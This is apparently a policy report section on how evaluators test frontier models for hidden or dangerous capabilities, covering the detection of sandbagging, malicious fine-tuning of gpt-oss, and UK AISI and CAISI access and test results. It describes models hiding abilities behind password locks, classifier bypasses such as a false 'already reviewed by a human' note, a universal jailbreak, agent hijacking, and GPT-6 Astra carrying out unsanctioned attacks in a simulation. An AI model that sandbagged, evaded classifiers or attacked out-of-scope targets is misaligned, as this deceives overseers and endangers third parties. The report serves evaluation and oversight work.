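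But the same experiment shows why the reviewer needs a comparison model. When Finke and colleagues gave the original, unlocked model the same crude kinds of training, its score fell from 71% to between 24% and 32%. The training damaged the skill while removing the lock. A reviewer who saw only the locked model reach 31% would have put its ability at less than half the real level. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against tampering, measures general ability alongside harmfulness after each attack, which helps testers notice this kind of damage.

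The best comparison is with a model of similar skill that the reviewer has good reason to think is not hiding ability, perhaps a checkpoint from before safety training. If both models gain ten points after fine-tuning on the same examples, the cause is probably ordinary learning or better formatting. If the comparison model gains two points and the suspect model gains thirty, hidden ability is much more likely. A suitable checkpoint may be hard to find for a frontier model, and a much weaker one may gain less because it learns less from each example.

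Some researchers have tried adding random noise to a model's weights, since noise cannot teach it anything. Jang and colleagues found that moderate noise temporarily improved their underperforming models, while models performing normally only got worse. The results in UK AISI's study were less clear. On average, the best score with noise was about 9% higher than the score without it on tests where a model was sandbagging, and about 4% higher where it was not. That difference is too small and inconsistent to show whether a particular model is sandbagging.

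### When fine-tuning changes nothing

A score that stays low after fine-tuning is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the training would have revealed that ability. A reviewer can test this by asking the developer to train a copy of the same model to hide a related skill it is known to have unless the prompt contains a password, and then trying to recover the skill with the same number of examples and training steps. If the skill doesn't return, the low score on the dangerous task means very little. If it does, the reviewer knows that the training can at least recover an ability hidden in this simple way.

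The developer should make a second copy that is harder to unlock, since Finke's purpose-built model stayed locked after training that opened an ordinary password lock. For both copies, the reviewer should use demonstrations about as good as those available for the dangerous task. Perfect answers to coding problems might open the lock easily, but that result would be weak evidence about a biology test for which the only demonstrations came from a weaker model.

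## Fine-tuning to imitate an attacker, and what a right to fine-tune would include

When a reviewer fine-tunes a model to find out what an attacker could make it do, abilities that the training adds count as much as abilities it reveals. The reviewer no longer has to explain why a score rose, but does have to train the model about as well as the attacker would.

The attacker might be a customer, someone who has stolen the weights or, if the weights are public, anyone who downloads them. Customers have had the least freedom to fine-tune. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI sold supervised fine-tuning for its GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning for o4-mini, while Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. The institute listed no such service for either company's newest model, so a reviewer testing those models would mainly have had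 to imitate a thief.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the High threshold there and a little extra training was unlikely to close the gap.

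"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes an attacker with technical skill, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability after some adjustment of the training settings. They then trained a separate version for each domain. They trained the biology version to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with access to a terminal and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level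 exercises for the final test.

They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High in both domains. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, so that refusals would not lower its scores.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below |
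| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Finding errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused every question. SecureBio also ran four tests of its own, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

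Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. On the professional exercises, the fine-tuned version's score was within the margin of error of the original's. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card (2025), it was three percentage points below o3's. No model solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which its earlier training was already meant to correct.

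Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

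OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, even after this training. The company also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether the release would give attackers something they could not already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. The researchers had not fine-tuned those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

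The study is good evidence that an attacker with this budget and these methods could not have made gpt-oss much better at hacking. The biology result is less reassuring. METR's (2025) review of the method noted that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the claim that gpt-oss was below High depended heavily on how well that test represented the skills an attacker needs.

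An attacker might also have done better by restoring the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, but they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way, and found little difference between the two on biology. This suggests that restoring the data would not have helped much, but also that filtering it had provided little protection. For specialised biology models, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can survive filtering and that common techniques, including fine-tuning, can recover it. A developer that cites data filtering as a safeguard should therefore test whether the protection survives fine-tuning.

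Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a new model with existing open models can miss a gradual rise in capability. If each release scored two points above the best existing model, ten releases would raise the top score by 20 points without any of them looking important. A reviewer should therefore also check the score against a fixed danger threshold.

### Later open-weight models

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now old. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A finding that gpt-oss added little in 2025 is not evidence about models as capable as GLM-5.2.

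A reviewer also cannot assume that further training will always add as little hacking ability as it added to gpt-oss. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubles the older model's scores on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. All the gains came from post-training, and the company says cyber ability grew faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. An AI company can do more training than most criminals, so this does not show what a thief with a few million dollars could achieve. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and a state could have attempted something similar.

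Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI and Z.ai later co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits who could do it.

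Other developers have done less than OpenAI did. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before releasing their weights in 2026. The modified versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. As described, the company only trained the models to stop refusing. It did not try to teach them biology or hacking, so the results are weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve by doing so.

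Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning when it tested Code World Model, an open-weight coding model. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the company assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a poor assumption for a model anyone can copy, because one expert can modify it and publish the result. People had already published "uncensored" versions of several open models by the time OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking exercise without attempting it, possibly because of their safety training. It accepted that malicious fine-tuning would make the assessment more complete and plans to include it in future reports.

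People without bad intentions can also make a model more dangerous. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and a company that trains a model to be better at biology may publish the result. A reviewer of an open-weight release should consider what these people might produce.

### Why outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method for the gpt-oss training, but did not ask outsiders to repeat the training. It explained that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments on this scale. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and earlier results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and could question the researchers for an hour.

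The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. Some of the recommendations it acted on changed the experiment. OpenAI added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It also began to separate refusals from other failures in its results. It declined to apply stronger scaffolding to every test because it expected little further gain.

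METR, which had made 17 of the recommendations, was satisfied with most of the response but not with OpenAI's explanation of what would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge whether the training was a serious attempt to raise the scores, but not whether the scores were low enough.

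The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The transcripts METR first received came from o4-mini, so they were not direct evidence of how well the later training of gpt-oss had gone. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI required it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

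A review like this can find a missing test, unsuitable training data or an unrealistic attacker, but it cannot confirm that the developer followed the plan competently or that no other method would have produced a more dangerous model. SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned gpt-oss partly addressed the first problem by giving outsiders their own measurement of the finished model. An outsider would have had to try other ways of training the model to address the second.

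OpenAI's reason for not offering this is convincing for a training run costing millions of dollars, but much less so for a short one. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps to restore knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a small model. Outsiders could have attempted something comparable on gpt-oss before its release, with data that OpenAI did not have. Anyone could do so afterwards, but by then OpenAI could no longer withhold the weights if the result was alarming.

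### What the right would need to include

A developer could let a reviewer fine-tune a model but make the result almost meaningless, for example by screening out every dangerous training example. To be useful, the right to fine-tune has to cover several practical matters, including which training data the reviewer can use.

The reviewer should be able to choose the training data, and the developer should not filter it for harmful content. Charnock and colleagues call this "unfiltered fine-tuning". A commercial fine-tuning service has good reason to reject a file of working exploits, but an attacker with the model's weights could train on that file unchecked. The developer should also switch off any filters on the fine-tuned model's answers.

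Reviewers should be able to use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning is quicker when they have good examples. But for gpt-oss, OpenAI got its gains in biology from reinforcement learning, and training the model to imitate solutions to hacking exercises did not help. Reinforcement learning also requires reviewers to define what counts as success and to give the model the tools it needs during training, such as a terminal if it will use one to attack networks.

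The reviewer needs some control over the training settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights and when training stops. OpenAI had to adjust its settings to remove refusals without damaging gpt-oss, and it consulted its own specialists on which worked best. An outsider limited to one default configuration might damage the model and mistake the damage for a lack of capability. Access to copies saved during the run would also help, since the last copy is not always the best. The reviewer should use one set of tasks to choose a copy and another to measure its final score, as Wallace and colleagues did with their hacking exercises.

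The reviewer's computing budget should match that of the attacker named in the safety case. A few short runs may be enough to represent a criminal who only wants to remove refusals. To represent the attacker in OpenAI's study, the reviewer would need millions of dollars. If the developer will pay for only a tenth of that, the reviewer should say that the result covers only attackers with the smaller budget.

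Time matters as much as money, because the reviewer may need several attempts. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The period can be even shorter for open-weight models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. A reviewer who received the model only at launch would have had 11 days to prepare the data, train the model, test it and persuade the company to change its plans.

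Finally, the developer should not be able to read or keep the reviewer's training data. A government may want to train the model on undisclosed vulnerabilities or secret biological results. If the developer kept the data, a thief could steal them, and later models might be trained on them and do misleadingly well on the government's tests. One possible protection is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are still cumbersome and probably need to become more efficient before people can rely on them for large computations. For now, a government may have to train the model on similar public examples instead of its most sensitive data, which would make its imitation of a hostile state less convincing.

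### Three ways to provide it

A developer can let the reviewer train the model through an interface, carry out the training to the reviewer's specification, or hand over the weights.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer controls | Who could see the training data | Why the score might be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training interface | The data, the rewards and any settings the developer makes available | The developer, unless it uses something like a secure enclave | Undisclosed filters, fixed settings or too small a budget |
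| Training by the developer | The plan and the final tests | The developer's training staff | The developer may do the work badly |
| Possession of the weights | Everything | Only the reviewer's own staff | The reviewer may lack skill or computing power |

The best compromise is usually an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers but lets the reviewer try an idea, look at the result and change the next run. Companies already sell such services. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, lets users bring their own data, write their own measure of error for the training to reduce, and control the training steps. The provider can still monitor users and withdraw their access. That monitoring conflicts with the reviewer's need for secrecy, so a government would have to negotiate different terms. Tinker's existence suggests that the engineering is manageable, at least for the models it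 hosts.

Training by the developer makes more sense for very large runs, because the reviewer can use the company's equipment and experience. But the company then controls an experiment in which it probably hopes for a low score. The reviewer can guard against careless work by adding examples of a harmless skill that the model could not already have, such as writing in an invented programming language, to the training data. If the finished model has not learned the language, the reviewer should not trust a low score on hacking. The reviewer should also run the final tests, as SecureBio did in biology.

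Giving the reviewer the weights allows the most freedom but creates the greatest risk of theft. It is easiest to justify shortly before an open-weight release, when the developer is about to publish them anyway. Even then, someone has to do the fine-tuning. CAISI could have downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 like anyone else. When it tested the model's safeguards, it measured resistance to jailbreak prompts and noted that people who run the model themselves can bypass the safeguards anyway.

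### Theft, secrets, cost and dangerous by-products

The risk of theft is a strong objection to handing over the weights of a closed model. A second organisation would have to protect them from the same states and criminals, and a single theft could not be undone. Letting reviewers fine-tune the model through an interface avoids most of this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, where even an interface seems too risky, vetted evaluators work under supervision at the developer's premises.

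Trade secrets are harder to protect, since people can learn about a system without copying it. An evaluator who can see a model's next-word probabilities may be able to infer details of its design. Access to the model's internal calculations could reveal more, possibly even some of the weights. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Companies can reduce this risk by using non-disclosure agreements and dividing duties so that no single person sees everything. A reviewer can also fine-tune a model without seeing most of these details, through an interface that accepts data and settings but doesn't reveal how the company's training software works.

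If a non-disclosure agreement lets the developer veto the reviewer's report, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the reviewer found a serious problem. An agreement could protect the technical details while leaving a government reviewer free to tell ministers, and preferably the public, whether the claim that the model is incapable of serious harm still held after fine-tuning.

The objection about cost is partly right, because few governments would want to spend millions of dollars on every new model, and each large run takes computing capacity that the developer could use for something else. But a reviewer can begin with short runs and ask for a long one only if the early scores approach the danger threshold or the safety case includes a wealthy attacker. It is reasonable to expect a company to pay for testing a claim that even a state could not make its model dangerous. Charnock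 and colleagues suggest saving staff time by using common standards, which would leave less to negotiate for each model, and by appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

Lack of skill is a more serious problem, because poor training produces a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety. OpenAI said in 2025 that few outsiders could have matched its training of gpt-oss, and it was probably right. An interface can give reviewers the equipment they need, but not the judgement to choose data, rewards and settings. An inexperienced government team can still refute a claim that a model lacks a capability by raising its score, but the team may not yet be skilled enough to confirm such a claim.

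The training also produces things that would be dangerous if they leaked, including the modified model, the data and the knowledge of what worked. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method and did not release the modified weights. Reviewers can take similar precautions, and can also keep the modified model on the developer's servers and delete it after testing. For an open-weight release, the modified model adds little danger, because an attacker could soon make a similar one from the public weights.

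The danger is greater for a closed model, since the reviewer may be creating the most capable weapons adviser in existence. In cybersecurity, the reviewer can keep the fine-tuned model on an isolated network and still measure what it can do. In biology, the reviewer could train the model on harmless laboratory problems that require the same skills, instead of collecting instructions for real weapons. The score would be a less direct estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but the reviewer should accept that. If a better estimate would require assembling a training set of working weapon designs, the objection holds and nobody should run the test.

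## What British and American government testers have received

UK AISI and CAISI have both tested models with some or all of their safeguards removed, and UK AISI has received two checkpoints of one model. But in the public accounts of these tests, neither the companies nor the institutes report that a government tester fine-tuned any particular closed model.

The table lists the main tests. "Not disclosed" means that the companies and institutes did not say in these accounts whether the testers had that kind of access.

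| Tester | Developer | Date | Version supplied | Safeguards | Checkpoint | Fine-tuning | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes together | OpenAI | Late 2024 | o1, with faults in using tools | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A "limited period" |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Anthropic | Up to September 2025 | Models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and some helpful-only variants | From none to full | Access at "various stages" of development, no details | Not disclosed | Continuing collaboration |
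| UK AISI | OpenAI | May to August 2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 systems, and helpful-only variants | Some switched off, including account bans | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About three months, then continuing |
| CAISI | OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, early and released versions | On in the reported attack | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| UK AISI | Anthropic | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not disclosed | An earlier one | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
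| UK AISI | Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not disclosed | A newer one | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| CAISI | Several, not named for each test | Up to May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models | "Frequently" reduced or removed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| UK AISI | OpenAI | Before release in September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber classifiers off | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
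| UK AISI | OpenAI | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release | Cyber safeguards off | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tested over four days |

### The 2024 agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, said when testers would get access but not how extensive that access would be, so a company that supplied only the finished product shortly before launch would have fitted the description.

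UK AISI wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before it changed its name in February 2025. In it, the institute asked for a helpful-only version alongside the release model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning through an interface. It said it was essential to draw out a model's full capabilities as far as possible. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators, and suggested that developers could guarantee not to log its tests.

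UK AISI listed fine-tuning among the methods it was already using, but did not name the models. It might have trained open-weight models or used a service that any customer could buy, so the list is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had given it special access. It also admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be getting close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

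UK AISI's time estimates help in judging the later tests. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with hand-made prompts and some expert red-teaming would take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments would take several weeks. UK AISI gave no separate estimate for fine-tuning. To save time, it designed its tests and planned its reports before a model arrived. A team could also collect fine-tuning examples in advance, but it could not find training settings that work until it had the model.

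UK AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembled the one due for release. This would give testers more time, but the institute said nobody had settled how similar the two models had to be.

### The joint test of o1

The British and American institutes tested o1 together before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. The version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and made no claims about any other version of o1.

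| Test | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

The hacking results conflict. Some of this could be chance, since the American gap is only four challenges. But o1's trouble with tools, which METR also noticed, could have lowered its scores on tasks where it had to act as an agent.

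In the biology tests, o1 scored higher on research questions when the American institute gave it bioinformatics software, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results. The American testers had expert help from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and others, which few private evaluators could get.

The institutes were comparing o1 with older models, not trying to set an upper bound on its capabilities, and they called their findings preliminary. NIST did not disclose whether o1's safeguards were on. If they were, refusals could also have lowered the scores.

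### The September 2025 accounts

Both companies gave much more detail on 12 September 2025, when they published accounts of their work with the two governments. Most of this work tested safeguards by trying to get harmful answers past a model's protections, rather than measuring whether the model could produce those answers at all.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers a range of models, "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". Testers could develop an attack on a version with little protection, then adapt it to versions with more. Anthropic also gave them documents on how its safeguards were designed and let them see the scores its classifiers assigned to each exchange. After a failed attack, testers could use those scores to tell whether their next attempt came closer to succeeding.

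The testers found, for example, that they could get past the classifiers with a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

Helpful-only variants supported this work. Anthropic says they allowed more precise scoring of harmful output and "capability benchmarking". If a jailbroken model gives a vague answer, for example, the tester can compare it with the helpful-only version's answer to see how much the safeguards held back. Capability benchmarking is more relevant to an inability argument, but Anthropic published no scores from it and did not say which models or institutes it involved.

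Readers could mistake two of Anthropic's phrases for evidence of deeper access. The company writes that testers first attacked "base models", which in context probably means versions without the added protections, not models straight from pretraining. It also writes that the institutes had access at various stages of development. That could mean several checkpoints from one training run, but could equally mean prototypes of the classifiers or one early copy of each new model.

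OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access for its work on biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists helpful-only variants "with certain guardrails removed", unreleased safeguard prototypes, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The company also switched off some protections so that UK AISI could test the others separately. The work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

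OpenAI also stopped its system from banning UK AISI's accounts. Towards the end of the period, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. Testers should have this advantage when they are trying to find the worst that an attacker could do.

UK AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities to OpenAI and judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. This is good evidence for a safety case that relies on safeguards, but much weaker evidence for an argument that the model is not capable of serious harm.

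CAISI's work with OpenAI that summer tested the security of a product, ChatGPT agent. Its team had early access to the agent and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because CAISI was testing the product's security, the results are little evidence of what the model could do for a criminal. OpenAI says CAISI had also been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but does not describe the versions it supplied for those evaluations. The helpful-only variants it lists went to UK AISI.

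The institutes confirmed these accounts in general terms. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers to "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies for details.

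Neither company mentions fine-tuning. There may be an innocent reason, since the testers were attacking products that ordinary users could prompt but not retrain, and fine-tuning would have done little to help them learn whether they could evade a classifier. Fine-tuning would have mattered much more if the companies had asked the institutes to confirm that a model was not capable of serious harm.

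### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 measured capability directly. The main test in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that UK AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No model had completed the full attack before.

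The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Anthropic then supplied a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to do.

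*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helps explain the difference. It distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger April version that Anthropic gave to partner companies. UK AISI's first results seem to come from the early version. Anyone who concluded from those results that Cooling Tower was beyond the model's ability would therefore have underestimated the version those companies received.

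This is the clearest public case of a government tester receiving more than one checkpoint of the same model. It still falls far short of a series of checkpoints that could show whether safety training had hidden an ability. UK AISI did not say what Anthropic had changed, so the newer checkpoint might have had more training in hacking, refused less often or handled its tools better. UK AISI also did not say whether safeguards were on for either test.

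The failures did not show the most that even the first checkpoint UK AISI tested could do. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

By May, UK AISI's shorter hacking exercises had become too easy to show how capable the best models were. The newer Mythos Preview solved the six longest exercises every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI deliberately kept this limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledged that it understates what the models can do.

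### What CAISI has disclosed

CAISI has described its access mostly in general terms. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can evaluate national security risks thoroughly. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

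This is the best public evidence that CAISI regularly tests pre-safeguard models. But "frequently" could mean nearly every test or a large minority. A model with reduced safeguards could be a helpful-only version or the release model with one filter switched off. The 40 evaluations appear to include tests before and after release, and CAISI did not say in how many of them developers had removed safeguards. It did not mention checkpoints or fine-tuning.

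The agreements also allow CAISI to test models in classified environments with experts from across government. Testers could then use secret attack methods without showing them to the developer's ordinary staff. Such environments would also be useful for fine-tuning models on secret data, but permission to test models there does not include permission to train them.

CAISI has since published less. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. CAISI still issued a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent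 leader.

The centre also had a new name by then, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The terms of American testing are also hard to find out. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

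CAISI may therefore have had deeper access than anyone outside government can confirm. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of a dangerous test, but CAISI could disclose, without helping an attacker, whether safeguards were off and whether it fine-tuned the model. Until it does, outsiders can infer very little about whether a model lacks a dangerous ability from a developer's statement that CAISI tested it.

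### UK AISI's Zero Energy test

UK AISI has continued to publish, and its December 2026 account of two OpenAI models is among the most detailed of any government capability test. Because models had begun to finish its existing cyber ranges, the institute spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

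The Zero Energy range simulates a company network that follows many recommended security practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted by its builders for models to find. Its purpose, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether a model could find a route into such a network and exploit that route without human help.

Between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute ran the model on this network without its cyber safeguards. It also ran GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same way. The table's figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

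| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

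These results disprove any claim that the two models cannot break into a hardened network of this kind. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 78%, it would have had about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹²), assuming independent runs. UK AISI did not need a helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints or fine-tuning to show that the models had this ability, because refusals and hidden ability could only have lowered their scores.

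GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence. By the same calculation, a model that fails all 12 runs could still have a success rate of up to 22%. An attacker who needs to get in only once, and can pay for repeated attempts, might accept that rate. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also does not describe Sol as helpful-only, so trained refusals may have lowered its score. Sol's failures are consistent with OpenAI's July claim that the model was below the Critical level, but before relying on them, a reviewer would want results from a helpful-only or fine-tuned version.

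The network was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was actively defending it, and UK AISI reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute still considered that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical in cybersecurity. The test therefore examined a danger the developer had already acknowledged. UK AISI has not published an equally detailed confirmation of a developer's claim that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability.

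The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before its release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in which testers watched whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. They switched off its cyber classifiers and used other language models to simulate the whole environment so that nothing could reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Because the test measured how the model tends to behave, a low rate of attacks would not have shown that it was incapable of them.

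### The interruption in autumn 2026

Voluntary access can end without notice. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access, although it had reportedly given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published the story on 9 September. At about the same time, UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

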